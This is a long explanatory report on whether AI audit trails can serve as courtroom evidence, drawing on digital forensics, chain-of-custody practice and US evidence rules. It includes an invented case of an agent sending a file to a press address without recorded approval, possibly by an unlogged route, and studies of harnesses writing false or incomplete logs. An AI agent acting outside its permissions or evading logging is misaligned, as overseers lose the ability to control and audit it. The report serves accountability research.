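# Chain of custody for AI records: what would make audit trails good evidence

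## What an AI audit trail has to prove

An AI audit trail is a time-ordered set of records from which an outsider can reconstruct what people did to an AI system, what the system did, and who was responsible for each step. Developers and operators write these records while they train, test and run the system. Auditors, accident investigators, regulators and courts read them later, usually after something has gone wrong, and the party that wrote them is often the one under scrutiny. Two older fields have worked on the same problem for other kinds of records. Digital forensics is the practice of collecting and preserving electronic evidence, and the law of evidence governs what a court may consider.

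On 19 June 2026 a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, and crashed through the wall of a house, killing a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver told the sheriff's office that an automated driving system was on. Tesla disputed this within days. According to The Next Web's *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot* (2026), the company's head of AI software posted that vehicle data showed the driver overriding the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down. *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), a preliminary notice from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, later reported that the car's data showed the driver had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised), Tesla's driver-assistance software, and then overridden it by pushing the pedal to 100%. So both accounts may be partly right. Condon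 (2026), in *Runaway Tesla that crashed into a grandmother’s living room*, took the finding to suggest that the software was not to blame, but the NTSB had not yet determined a probable cause.

A security camera filmed the car's path but could not see the accelerator pedal. The published evidence about the pedal comes from the car's own data, which Tesla's hardware and software recorded. The victim's family has sued Tesla and the driver, and one of its alternative theories is "sudden unintended acceleration". If the car sped up without the driver pressing the pedal, the recorded pedal reading of 100% is false, even if the record has been carefully preserved since.

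### Who holds the records, and what kinds there are

The custodian of a record is the person or organisation that holds it. In Katy, investigators could take data from the wreck. In a lawsuit over an earlier crash in Florida, The Next Web notes, Tesla first told the plaintiffs that the crash data did not exist, but an independent researcher then recovered it. With a chatbot, there may be no such source of data outside the company. Fortune (2025) reported that after a murder-suicide in Connecticut, the victim's estate sued OpenAI, alleging that the company had declined to hand over the full history of the killer's chats with ChatGPT. In another case, over the suicide of a 16-year-old, OpenAI based its defence on a "full reading" of the chat history, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). Such a custodian can read everything before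 deciding what to argue, while the other side may have only fragments.

Definitions of an audit trail differ in how much they take in. One definition in NIST's *audit trail*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute, covers only who accessed a system and what they did there. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, add the decisions around the system, such as who approved a release and who waived a requirement. The wider definition suits AI better, because many disputes turn on a choice somebody made months before the harm. The records fall into three families:

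- Training records cover how a model came to be: the source and licence of each part of the training data, the filters the developer applied, and the settings and data version behind a released model.
- Evaluation records cover how someone tested it. Examples are the scores, the version of the test that produced them, and the limitations the developer knew of at sign-off.
- Deployment records cover the system in use. They include the model version that was live at a given moment, the instructions the operator had wrapped around it, and a log of what went in and what came out. For agents, meaning AI systems that act through software tools, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also asks developers to log each tool call and the plans the agent rejected.

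Investigating a single complaint can require several kinds of record. Ojewale and colleagues imagine a bank whose chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. To investigate, the bank has to find out which model version served that customer, which prompt templates and settings were active, who approved the rollout, and whether anyone pushed through an emergency fix. They write that in many organisations this information is scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads.

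A dispute can depend entirely on training records. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow. Two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, had been working on closely related problems, partly with OpenAI's own coding tool. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it "cannot rule out" that de-identified data from their usage had helped improve its models, though it called this unlikely. A day later, it told the New York Times it was "impossible" for Buckmaster's prompts from the last two months to have influenced the system, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*. The statements don't quite contradict each other, because only the later one is limited to one person and two months. To check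 either, an outsider would need records of what went into training, which OpenAI itself holds.

### Five questions to ask of any record

A challenger can attack a record in five separate ways, and a good answer to one of them does little for the others.

1. Is the record what its proponent, the party offering it as evidence, says it is? Lawyers call the showing authentication.
2. Has it changed since a stated moment? A record that has not changed has integrity.
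3. Is anything missing? A trail that lacks no record it should hold is complete.
4. Was the entry true when the person or program wrote it?
5. Did the system behind it work properly? This is reliability: whether the process that produces such records or results gives accurate ones.

AI output is harder to authenticate than a letter or a photograph. Suppose a user produces a harmful answer from a chatbot and says a certain model wrote it. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) points out that the provider may have updated or retired the model before anyone investigates. Even an investigator who has the right model may not get the same answer twice, because models can respond differently to identical input. Rerunning the prompt is therefore weak evidence of whether the model wrote the answer, even if the rerun reproduces it.

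Disclosing only selected log entries can do as much damage as deleting the rest. After a Tesla Cybertruck hit a barrier on a Houston overpass in August 2025, Elon Musk said the logs showed that the driver had disengaged the software four seconds before impact. Electrek's *Tesla says FSD was off before Cybertruck crash* argued that the dashcam video conflicted with his account. The four-second figure may be accurate, but a reader still needs the entries from before the disengagement to know what the car was doing when the driver took over.

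### What hashes and signatures can settle

Two standard techniques do much to establish integrity and authentication. The first is hashing. A hash is a short fixed-length value that a public formula computes from data. Under SHA-256, a widely used formula, the word "hello" gives a 64-character value that begins 2cf24dba. Capitalising the first letter flips a single bit in the usual encoding, but the value then begins 185f8db3 and the rest changes too. The formula works on a log or the many gigabytes of a large model, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. If an investigator notes the hash of a log on Monday and gets the same value on Friday, the log has not changed in between.

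A digital signature ties data to a signer. The signer keeps one of two linked keys secret and publishes the other. Software combines the secret key with the hash of the data to make the signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the data. A valid signature shows that somebody with the secret key signed exactly this data, but other evidence is needed to show who had access to the key.

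A company that holds the log, the hash and the secret key can edit the log, recompute the hash and sign again, and every check will pass. To detect such an edit, an outsider needs a copy of the hash from before the dispute. Tamper-evident logs are one way to provide this for every entry.

### One log line

The line below simplifies an invented teaching example from *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026). A firm uses an AI agent to email documents and states that a person approves every external email.

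```
2026-03-06T15:40:05Z  agent=doc-agent/2.4.1  tool=send_email
to=press@example.net  attachment=41ab...07  confirmed_by=user:alvarez
```

The line appears to show that version 2.4.1 of the agent sent a file to a press address and that someone using the account "alvarez" confirmed the email. The characters after "attachment" abbreviate the file's hash. Suppose the firm's logging software signed the line immediately and an outside party has held the line's hash ever since. Then both checks pass, so the line is authentic and nobody has altered it.

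It is still unclear whether the log is complete. In Zhao's example, the mail gateway, a separate machine that all external email must pass through, shows four emails with attachments from the agent's account, but the agent's log shows only three. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that skips the log, the log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the account. Without the gateway's records, nobody would know there was a fourth email.

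The confirmation records a click in the agent's own chat window. But under the firm's written policy, a person must approve a permission in advance on a separate authorization server, and in Zhao's case that server holds no permission for this email. So even if someone did click, the line is false as a record of approval under the policy. The line would also be identical if a programmer had set the software to fill in the name without any click.

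Records can be unreliable even when nobody lies. The machine's clock may run an hour slow, or the hashing routine may use an older copy of the attachment, in which case the other entries from that component are suspect too. Test scores can also mislead without anyone lying. Zhao describes a benchmark for methods that spot agents with more privileges than they need. On one of its data sources, a rule that used only the order of the declarations got a perfect score because of how the builders had assembled the data. Even if a developer signed that score, kept every record of the test and reported it honestly, a buyer would learn nothing about how the rule performs elsewhere.

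### How often the untested questions matter

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines the harness in real agent software, the program that passes messages between a model and its tools and also records the run. The researchers had one harness protect its record with a hash chain, in which each entry carries the hash of the one before, and then made it write false entries. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain verified in all 28 runs. This was inevitable, because a hash chain can only reveal changes made after an entry is written, but it shows that a verified chain doesn't prove a log is true. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for the legal treatment of AI systems, likewise acknowledges that an action nobody logged leaves no gap in a chain.

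Dai and colleagues' observations of unaltered software are more worrying. In 19 of 28 runs in one set, SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, omitted some of the model's tool calls from its records. When the model sent several calls in one reply, the harness rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. Across 365 unaltered records from five harnesses, Dai and colleagues found 33 that would mislead a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent. The faulty records look as orderly as the sound ones, and in all sixteen agent frameworks they audited, only the harness wrote the record.

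Careful reading misses many altered records. Dai and colleagues changed one item in each of 115 records and asked readers to spot the altered copies. One AI model flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the clean originals. Human readers, judging by majority vote in groups of three, flagged 37% of the altered copies and 10% of the originals. The researchers got far better results by comparing records with a separate ledger of the traffic between harness and model. On one set of runs, using rules fixed beforehand, this comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of the 84 clean records. However, the researchers controlled the sandbox used for the runs, and a commercial operator would have to let somebody else keep the ledger.

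Zhao gives a short proof of why the second, independent record matters. Suppose a firm never invents actions in its log but may leave some out. In one possible history, its agent sends two emails, both with permission. In another, the agent also sends a third without permission, and the firm omits it from the log. The log is identical in both histories, so anyone who reads only that log and declares that every email had permission will be wrong in the second history. The sound verdict is therefore "undecidable". Disproving such a claim is easier, because one genuine email without permission is enough, provided the record of permissions is complete. The proof assumes that the independent record is accurate and that the firm cannot tamper with it, which an investigator has to establish in each case.

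### Related questions about deepfakes and police tools

An AI audit trail concerns disputes in which the conduct of the AI system is itself the fact to prove. Courts also face AI in two other ways. One is the deepfake, AI-made sound or video that someone passes off as a recording of a real event. The argument is then about whether the event happened, and the AI system behind the fake may hardly matter. The other is police use of AI tools to learn about people, for instance to match a face on camera footage to a photograph. The court then wants to know how often such matches are wrong. These subjects can overlap with audit trails. A defendant who asks which version of the face-matching tool produced the match, and with what settings, is asking for its deployment records.

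### Who is asking

Admissibility and weight are separate decisions. A judge rules on admissibility, which is whether a court may consider an item at all. Whoever decides the facts, a jury or a judge sitting alone, then decides its weight, which is how much the item counts. Forensics Wiki's *Digital evidence* lists "admissible" and "believable" as separate traits that computer evidence needs in court. A court can admit a log and then give it almost no weight because the opponent has shown that entries are missing. Loosening the rules of admissibility only moves that argument to a later stage of the case.

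An internal auditor doesn't have to satisfy an admissibility rule, and can usually inspect the systems, question the engineers and trace a sample of actions from an independent source into the log. If a record is missing, Zhao advises reporting the claim as undecidable, naming the record that would have settled it, and listing the loss as a separate fault. The weak point is independence, because the auditor works for the organisation that wrote the logs.

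A regulator works from outside the company and can often order it to produce records. It wants to know whether the company met its duties. If keeping records was one of those duties, a gap in them may be a breach regardless of what the AI system did. Regulators tend to apply looser rules of evidence than courts, but their decisions can be appealed to a judge, so records that satisfied the regulator may later be examined more strictly.

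In a civil court, the claimant generally has to show that a version of events is more likely than not, often using records that the other side holds. A pedal reading of 100%, with no sign of a mechanical fault, might well be enough. In a criminal court, the prosecution has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. The same reading could fall short of that standard if nobody had tested the sensor, or if the prosecution could not account for who had held the data between the crash and the trial. The driver would not have to show that the sensor failed.

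## How digital forensics keeps evidence sound

A chain of custody is the documented history of who held an item of evidence, when, and what they did to it. A prosecutor relies on one to show, for example, who held a car's data between a crash and the trial. The practice is older than computers, and police officers have long signed for physical evidence such as knives and bags of drugs. Data is harder to look after because somebody can copy or change a file without leaving a visible mark. An operating system may also add, change or delete data without the user noticing, as Williams notes in the *ACPO Good Practice Guide for Digital Evidence* (2012), written for Britain's Association of Chief Police Officers (ACPO).

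### One disk, from desk to courtroom

In a hypothetical case, police suspect a bookkeeper of paying suppliers who do not exist. They arrive at the office with a warrant and find a desktop computer under the bookkeeper's desk, switched on.

The officers first decide what to take. Williams tells them to have reasonable grounds for each device, so they leave the receptionist's tablet. One officer, Reed, takes charge of labelling and recording every item, as NIST's *Guide to Integrating Forensic Techniques into Incident Response* (Kent, Chevalier and colleagues, 2006) recommends. Reed photographs the cables and the screen before anybody touches the machine. He notes that its clock is seven minutes slow, because the times stored on the disk may need the same correction.

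Next the officers isolate the computer, since an accomplice with a remote login could still delete files. Unplugging the network cable is usually enough, but Brezinski and Killalea warn in *Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving* (2002) that a hidden program may wipe the evidence once the computer is disconnected. They also advise against trusting any software on the suspect machine. So a technician, Okafor, runs her own tools from a read-only drive and copies the computer's working memory, which will be lost when the power goes off. Reed then seals the computer in a numbered bag.

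At the laboratory, Okafor removes the disk and connects it through a write blocker, a device that lets her read the disk but not write to it. Her software copies the disk bit by bit, including the areas the computer treats as empty, where deleted files often survive. She then computes the hashes of the original and the copy. If the hashes match, the copy is exact.

The original goes under a new seal and into a locker. Okafor makes a second copy from the first, and an examiner works only on the second copy, because analysis tends to change the recorded time each file was last opened. If something goes wrong, the examiner can start again with a fresh copy.

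The examiner finds a deleted spreadsheet of false suppliers and compares its dates with the firm's bank statements. The report describes each tool and step, and must also address rival explanations. Kent and colleagues want analysts to try to prove or disprove each plausible one. In this case, a colleague may have used the bookkeeper's password. The disk can show which account created the spreadsheet, but probably not who was at the keyboard.

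### What the custody form rules out

Everyone who handles the disk adds to its custody form. The entries below mostly follow the lists in Brezinski and Killalea and in Kent and colleagues, with details from the invented case.

| Field | Entry | What it helps to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Hard disk, serial number ending 4471 | Somebody swapped in another disk |
| Discovery | Room 2, 3 March, 09:40, Reed | The disk came from somewhere else |
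| Clock | Seven minutes slow | The examiner put events at the wrong time |
| Hash | SHA-256 value of disk and copy, 15:30 | Somebody changed either one after copying |
| Seal and storage | Seal 20817 at the office, 20818 after copying; locker 6 | Somebody opened the bag unnoticed |
| Transfers | Reed to Okafor, 14:15, by hand, both signatures | Nobody was responsible for the disk at some point |
| Work done | Okafor, 3 March, copying, name and version of tool | Somebody did unrecorded work on the disk |

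The hash cannot reveal changes made during the first six hours. If an officer had opened files on the computer at noon, the disk and the copy would still have matched at 15:30. For that period the court can rely only on the seal and the signatures, and its own rules determine how a missing signature affects the prosecution's case.

### The guidance behind the procedure

The international standard for the early stages of this work, up to the locker, is ISO/IEC's *Guidelines for identification, collection, acquisition, and preservation of digital evidence* (2012), which practitioners know by its number, 27037. It contains four requirements for handling:

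- Auditability: an independent assessor can check what the handlers did, because they documented it.
- Repeatability: the same process gives the same result in the same environment, for example on the same computer and hard drive.
- Reproducibility: the process also gives that result in a different environment, with another computer or another operator.
- Justifiability: the handlers can defend their choice of method.

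Any competent laboratory can recompute the hash of Okafor's copy, so that result is repeatable and reproducible. Where technical circumstances prevent this, the value of the evidence falls considerably, according to *Safeguarding the Evidential Value of Forensic Cryptocurrency Investigations* (2019). But a repeatable result can still be wrong. A program that misreads a date format will make the same mistake in every laboratory.

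Records may not be auditable even when a standard requires them to be. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) examined forensic laboratories' reports on their own tests of software that interprets mixed DNA samples. Under the standard for those tests, laboratories should document the tests in enough detail for others to reproduce them. Yet each report described its test samples only as "varying" in such things as the amount of DNA and the proportions of the mixture, which was too vague for anyone to recreate the samples.

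Williams's guide for the British police rests on four principles:

1. Nobody working for the police should change data that a court may later rely on.
2. Anyone who has to open the original data must be competent to do so, and able to explain in court why they did it and what effect it had.
3. Investigators should keep a record of every process they apply to the evidence, so that an independent third party could repeat it and get the same result.
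4. The person in charge of the investigation is responsible for seeing that everyone follows the law and these principles.

Copying the memory of a running computer changes it slightly, because the copying program takes up some of that memory. Okafor may still copy it under principle 2, provided she can tell the court what changed.

Kent and colleagues wrote NIST's guide for organisations that investigate incidents on their own systems, and they warn against using it as the basis for a criminal investigation. They divide the work into collection (gathering the data and protecting its integrity), examination (extracting the relevant parts), analysis (drawing conclusions, or deciding that none can be drawn yet) and reporting. In one of their examples, a firewall log has millions of records, but only five concern the incident. If the analysts copied the whole log before looking for those five,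 an opponent who suspects there is a sixth can search the same copy.

Brezinski and Killalea's guidelines were published as RFC 3227, part of a numbered series of standards and advice from internet engineers. They also tell investigators to collect the most short-lived evidence first. Their example starts with the processor's registers and cache. Next come the computer's memory and its tables of connections and running programs, followed by temporary files, the disk, relevant logs on other machines, the network layout and, last, archived backups. A register can change millions of times a second, while a backup tape may last for years. For the same reason, they tell investigators to collect first and analyse later, and to leave the machine running until they have finished collecting. An AI service needs its own order, because the text a model is working on may disappear in seconds while the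 model file stays on a server for years.

### Which versions are current

All of these documents are old, and none has a newer edition. ISO and IEC confirmed the 2012 text of ISO/IEC 27037 in 2018 and closed their latest review of it in December 2023. The web guide *ISO/IEC 27037*, updated in August 2026, still lists the first edition as current. NIST still offers its 2006 guide, whose table of common storage media begins with the floppy disk. RFC 3227 remains the internet engineers' "best current practice" on the subject after 24 years.

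The group that drafted the British principles submitted its text in March 1998, one of the first contributors recalls in SCL's *Computer forensics and the ACPO guide*. ACPO closed in 2015, but a police standards board reviewed the ACPO (2012) guide in March 2021 and judged it "current and relevant". Horsman, however, questions in *ACPO principles for digital evidence* whether the principles are still wholly valid after so long without regular evaluation. Forensic work for criminal cases in England and Wales now also falls under a statutory code, whose second version took effect on 2 October 2025, according to Digital Forensics Magazine's *Forensic Science Regulator Statutory Code of Practice, Version 2* (2025).

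Some of the details are out of date. The 2012 standard names MD5 and SHA-1 as common hash formulas, but researchers have built pairs of different files that share a value under each of them, so a new procedure should use SHA-256 or something equally strong. A bigger problem is that 27037 covers traditional computers and storage media but, as the web guide notes, not cloud computing. FTI Consulting's *Adapting Digital Forensics Techniques When Evidence Lives in the Cloud* (2026) describes evidence spread over many online services, each with its own rules on how long it keeps data. Investigators have to look elsewhere for advice on such evidence, for instance to *Best Practices for Digital Evidence Acquisition, Preservation, and Analysis* (2025) from SWGDE, a US working group, which covers evidence that cloud providers hold.

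### Forensic readiness

An organisation can also prepare for incidents by building enough capability to identify, collect, preserve and analyse digital evidence, which ISO/IEC call forensic readiness. Kent and colleagues give practical examples, such as switching on systems' audit logs, sending copies of them to a secure central server, making regular backups, and archiving old versions of procedures in case a court later asks which one staff were following. Switching on a log only after discovering an intrusion can alter the evidence and alert the intruder.

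Much of this advice assumes that the threat is someone without authority. A central log server stops an intruder on the mail machine from erasing the traces stored on the server, but the server's administrator can still erase them, and may work for the company that a claimant is suing.

### What carries over to AI records

Some AI records are fixed objects, and the procedure for the disk works for them almost unchanged. An investigator can hash, copy and seal a file of model weights (the numbers that training produces), a data set, or a log that an engineer exported on a particular day. Every transfer still needs an entry and two signatures, and analysts work on a copy, note how far off each clock was and consider rival explanations.

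In *Network Intrusion Forensic Detection System with Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Vela and Pellicer describe a forensic tool they built to classify network traffic. They train and test a model in one part of the system, then freeze it and record its hash. The part that handles real cases can run the frozen model but not retrain it. An investigator can therefore document that the model used on the evidence was the one that passed the tests.

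That guarantee covers little, because a hash check would pass a faulty model as readily as a correct one. Throughout development, the developers' own software had a bug that made it train a model with only two categories, even when the training data contained more. None of their benchmark data sets revealed the bug. When they tried the system on a real recording of network traffic, it classified all the legitimate traffic as malicious. After they fixed the bug, it labelled about 87% of that traffic correctly.

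### What has to change

The first change needed for AI logs is that custody has to start when the software writes the entry, ideally with a hash sent to an outside party straight away. Under Williams's guidance, the prosecution has to show that the evidence is the same as when the police first took possession of it. That works tolerably for a disk that the police seize by surprise and hash the same afternoon. But a complaint about a chatbot may arrive months after the conversation, and a custody form that starts when the company hands over the log leaves out those months. The form also needs to list every account that could alter or delete the entry, instead of one named holder. A transfer becomes a move from one storage system to another, and the outside party's copy of the hash replaces the seal.

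Copying is also harder. Okafor's copy covered the whole disk, including deleted files. A large AI service mixes many customers' data across many machines, and an investigator is unlikely to get a bit-by-bit copy of them all. Williams accepts that such a copy may be impossible for remote data, and that a competent person may have to retrieve the data from the live system. In practice, an engineer will often run a query and export the result, so the data is filtered before it is copied. Suppose the engineer asks for every entry from version 2.4.1 of an agent, but an emergency fix ran for two days under the label 2.4.1b. The export will omit those two days, and an opponent can't find them by searching it. To make such an omission visible, the custody record should contain the exact query, the time range, the account that ran it and the number of entries it returned. Ideally, an outsider could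 also watch the export or rerun the query.

Isolation also has to work differently for a chatbot. The police could unplug the bookkeeper's computer, but unplugging a chatbot would cut off all its users, and Kent and colleagues caution that even a few hours without a critical system can be very expensive. The company can instead leave the service running and preserve the model version, its settings and instructions, and the logs for the period under investigation. It has to do this before the next update or scheduled deletion.

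For AI systems, repeatability has to apply to how analysts read the record. Two analysts with the same exported log should arrive at the same sequence of events, even though the model may not repeat its answers. Running a prompt a hundred times can still show a court how often the model gives a harmful answer.

### Where the analogy fails

If the defence distrusts Okafor's copy of the disk, its own expert can take the original from the locker two years later and make another. A live log may have no equivalent original, because the service keeps adding entries and deleting old ones. If the first export was faulty, a second may be impossible. ISO/IEC's definition of tampering covers deliberately allowing a change to digital evidence as well as making one. Under that definition, a company that knowingly lets an automatic deletion run could be tampering, whatever a court later decides about the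 lost data.

The more serious failure is that an AI company investigating a complaint about its own product may be both the custodian and the defendant. Its employees make every entry on the form, so a full set of signatures shows only that they agree with one another. In the bookkeeper's case, the people who signed the form had not written the records and were not under suspicion. NIST's guide and RFC 3227 are also written mostly for an organisation that is investigating an intruder.

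In Williams's example, an investigator who wants to prove contact between two phone numbers would do better to ask the phone companies for their call data than to examine the phones, because that data is likely to be more comprehensive and its times are dependable. A phone company rarely has a stake in whether two suspects spoke. An AI developer's server logs may be just as comprehensive, but the developer could lose a lawsuit because of them. Spreading the register of hashes over several parties would stop the developer from rewriting it alone, but Vela and Pellicer report that many such schemes have never got beyond laboratory prototypes.

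The bookkeeper controlled the disk until the raid and could have set back the clock to give a file a false date, which no custody form would reveal. But the raid came as a surprise, and the copy included remnants of files that the bookkeeper may not have known were there. By contrast, a company that exports a log for a lawsuit knows what the dispute is about and chooses the query that selects the records.

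Kent and colleagues advise analysts to look for other sources of the same data when they can't get at the main one. The advice also applies when they can't trust the main source. In the fraud case, the bank has its own record of each payment, but someone who talks to a chatbot at home may have only screenshots.

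## Getting a machine-made record admitted in court

In 2007 the owners of a yacht and their insurer each asked a federal judge in Maryland to decide their dispute without a trial. Lightning had struck the yacht, and the two sides disagreed about what they had asked an arbitrator to settle. Both attached emails to prove their point, but neither offered anything to show that the emails were genuine. Judge Paul Grimm denied both requests. His opinion, *Lorraine v. Markel American Insurance Co.*, became a standard guide to electronic evidence in the United States because he went on to set out, in order, the questions such evidence has to pass under the Federal Rules of Evidence:

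1. Is it relevant?
2. Is it authentic?
3. If it is hearsay, does an exception let it in?
4. Is it an original, or an acceptable substitute for one?
5. Does the risk of unfair prejudice or confusion substantially outweigh its value?

This example uses the agent that emailed a file to a press address, with some invented details. The file belonged to an out-of-state client, which sues the firm in federal court. The contract said that a person would approve every external email, and the firm offers its log to show that an employee, Alvarez, approved this one. In September an engineer, Mensah, queries the log database for the agent's activity on 6 March, the day the email went out, and saves the result as a file.

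Relevance is easy, since the log makes it more or less likely that somebody approved the email. The other questions take more work.

### Authentication

Rule 901(a) requires the party offering a log to produce evidence "sufficient to support a finding" that it is authentic. Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the committee that proposes changes to the federal evidence rules, calls this a low standard in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026). The trial judge decides only whether a reasonable jury could find the log genuine. A judge who sees a 40% chance that the log is genuine should still admit it if reasonable jurors could put the chance above half.

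Mensah could meet this standard in a few minutes on the witness stand by explaining how she knows the logging system, what query she ran and how she recognises the file. The client's lawyer could then question her and argue to the jury that somebody had doctored the log.

The party offering a record sometimes fails to authenticate it. In *United States v. Vayner* (2014), a federal appeals court threw out a conviction because prosecutors had used a social-media page bearing the defendant's name and photograph without showing that he had created it. A screenshot with a chatbot's name at the top has the same weakness if no witness supports it. Normally, it would be enough for a user to testify that they typed the question and saw that answer appear.

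The evidence needed depends largely on what the proponent claims the item is. The firm can easily show that the file is the result of Mensah's query. If it calls the file a full record of what the agent did on 6 March, it needs evidence that the software logged everything and that the query left nothing out.

### Who signs the certificate, and what it states

Since December 2017, a written certificate has been able to replace a live witness for system-generated records under Rule 902(13) and for electronic copies under Rule 902(14).

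| | Rule 902(13) | Rule 902(14) |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | A record that an electronic process or system generated | Data copied from a device, storage medium or file |
| Who signs | A qualified person who knows the system, such as Mensah | A qualified person who made or checked the copy, such as a forensic examiner |
| What the certificate states | How the system makes the record, and that it produces an accurate result | That the copy is identical to the source, usually because their hashes match |
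| What the opponent may still contest | Whether the entries are true and complete, whether the system worked that day, hearsay, relevance | All of that, and whether anyone changed the source before the copying |

The signer usually makes the declaration under penalty of perjury, and it has to contain whatever a witness would have needed to say in court. A declaration that only repeats the rule's wording may fail. Mensah should explain what makes the software write a line, where the line is stored, how the clock is set, what her query asked for, and how she knows the system was working on 6 March. ComplexDiscovery, a news site on legal technology, lists similar points for any record: who created it, when, from what inputs and under whose supervision, and whether a witness can establish all this.

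The firm must also give the client reasonable written notice before the trial and let it inspect the log and the certificate. The client can then hire an expert, call Mensah as a witness or dispute the certificate before the judge. The drafters of Rule 902(13) noted, in a passage Furman quotes, that certification "does not preclude an objection that the information produced is unreliable". Neither rule bars an employee of the defendant from signing the certificate.

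A Rule 902(14) certificate proves less for this export than it would for a seized disk. Mensah can hash her file and the lawyer's copy, and a match will show that nobody changed the file on its way to court. But the file did not exist until she ran the query, so its hash can't show what happened in the database between March and September, or which entries her query missed.

In a criminal trial, the defendant's constitutional right to confront prosecution witnesses limits what a certificate can be used to prove. In *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009), the Supreme Court accepted that an official may certify a copy of an existing record, but ruled that a laboratory may not prove by affidavit alone that a substance was cocaine. By the same reasoning, a prosecutor could probably use a certificate to show that a log export is genuine. If the certificate also explained what the log meant for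 the defendant's guilt, the prosecutor would need to call its author.

### Hearsay, and records that no person wrote

Hearsay is a statement someone made outside the trial that a party offers to prove that the statement is true. Courts generally exclude it because the other side can't question the speaker. Under the federal rules, only a person can make a "statement", so a machine's output usually isn't hearsay.

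*United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015) distinguished assertions made by a machine from those made by a person under the hearsay rule. Border agents had arrested a man who said he was still on the Mexican side. Prosecutors offered a Google Earth satellite image with a digital tack, labelled with coordinates, on the US side. The appeals court held that the image, like any photograph, made no assertion. The tack did assert that those coordinates lay at that spot, but it was not hearsay because the program had placed and labelled it automatically after somebody typed in the numbers. If an agent had placed the tack by hand and typed a label, it would have been hearsay. The court left concerns about program errors to the rules on authentication, including Rule 901(b)(9), which concerns evidence that a system gives accurate results.

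The firm's export mixes the two kinds of material, so the court may have to treat it entry by entry.

| Entry | Source | What the firm wants to prove with it | Hearsay today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent called the email tool at 15:40:05 | Logging software | The agent sent the file | No |
| The account "alvarez" clicked "confirm" | A person clicked, and software recorded it | Somebody gave approval | Probably not, because the click gives approval instead of describing it |
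| "The client has cleared this" | Alvarez typed it | The client consented | Yes |
| "Sent the public version of the file" | The agent's language model wrote it | The file was not confidential | No, if the court follows *Lizarraga-Tirado* |

The firm might try to admit the message that Alvarez typed under Rule 803(6), the exception for business records. Somebody with knowledge of the events recorded must have made the record, or supplied the information for it, at or near the time they happened. The business must have kept the record in the course of its regular activity, and making such records must have been its regular practice. A custodian or another qualified person can show all this by testimony or certificate, and Mensah could sign that certificate too. The opponent can still defeat the exception by showing that the source of the information or the way the record was made is untrustworthy.

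Alvarez's message would probably fail this test. The person who knew whether the client had consented worked for the client and had no duty to report to the firm. Logging an outsider's remark routinely doesn't make it a business record. An incident report may also fail. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), the Supreme Court refused to treat a train driver's account of a crossing accident as a business record, because the railway had taken it with litigation in mind rather than to run trains. A timeline that the firm's staff write after the client sues has the same problem. The firm can usually export old entries for a lawsuit, as long as the software recorded them routinely at the time.

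To use the exception, the firm has to persuade the judge that it more likely than not meets the conditions, which is a stricter standard than the one for authentication. Furman traces this standard to a 1987 Supreme Court decision, and in May 2026 his committee recommended seeking public comment on adding it to the text of the rules.

The client could much more easily get the same log admitted against the firm. A party's own statements are not hearsay when its opponent offers them, and neither are statements its employees make about their work while employed there. Hearsay will therefore rarely keep out a log offered by someone suing an AI company, whose main difficulty will be obtaining it.

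#### If AI statements counted as hearsay

In 2026 the evidence scholar Jeffrey Bellin proposed treating AI statements as hearsay. In the firm's case, this would affect the last entry in the table, where a language model asserts in plain English that the file was the public version. That assertion is more like a clerk's note than a pin on a map. The firm can now offer it without satisfying any hearsay exception, but under the proposal it would need one. Rule 803(6) would fit awkwardly, because it requires the record's information to come from a person with knowledge. The proposal probably wouldn't affect the line that records the tool call, because ordinary logging software wrote it.

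The change would matter less in lawsuits over harm caused by chatbots. A family suing over a chatbot's advice usually offers the conversation to show what the chatbot told the user, not to prove that the advice was true. Words offered only to show what was said are not hearsay, even when a person wrote them.

Furman's committee thinks the hearsay rule probably doesn't apply, because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. But that reasoning could also support excluding AI output, since courts exclude much human hearsay because the speaker is not there to answer questions. A better argument for the committee's approach is that some AI output is demonstrably accurate. A court that tests reliability directly can admit a well-tested system's output and refuse the rest, whereas a hearsay rule sorts statements by who made them and why.

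### Originals and partial exports

A party that wants to prove what a document says generally has to produce the original. For electronic information, any printout or other readable output counts as an original if it accurately reflects the data, so the firm doesn't have to bring its database to court. A duplicate is also acceptable unless there is a genuine question about the original's authenticity or using the copy would be unfair. In *State v. Amyda* (2026), included in the papers of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), a defendant in Iowa argued that a video of him was a deepfake. The appeals court said that "bare conjecture" was not enough to raise a genuine question about authenticity.

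If the original entries are gone, the firm may prove their content in other ways, for instance with a screenshot, unless it lost or destroyed them in bad faith.

A filtered export is most open to challenge on whether it "accurately reflects" the data. Every line in Mensah's file may match the database even if her query missed a relabelled version such as 2.4.1b. Under Rule 106, the client can insist that the jury also see any other part of the log that in fairness belongs with the export, but only if the client knows that part exists.

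Judges rarely exclude a log on the last of Judge Grimm's questions. A judge might exclude thousands of pages of unexplained entries because they would confuse the jury, but would more likely tell the firm to summarize them.

### Why gaps in custody rarely keep a log out

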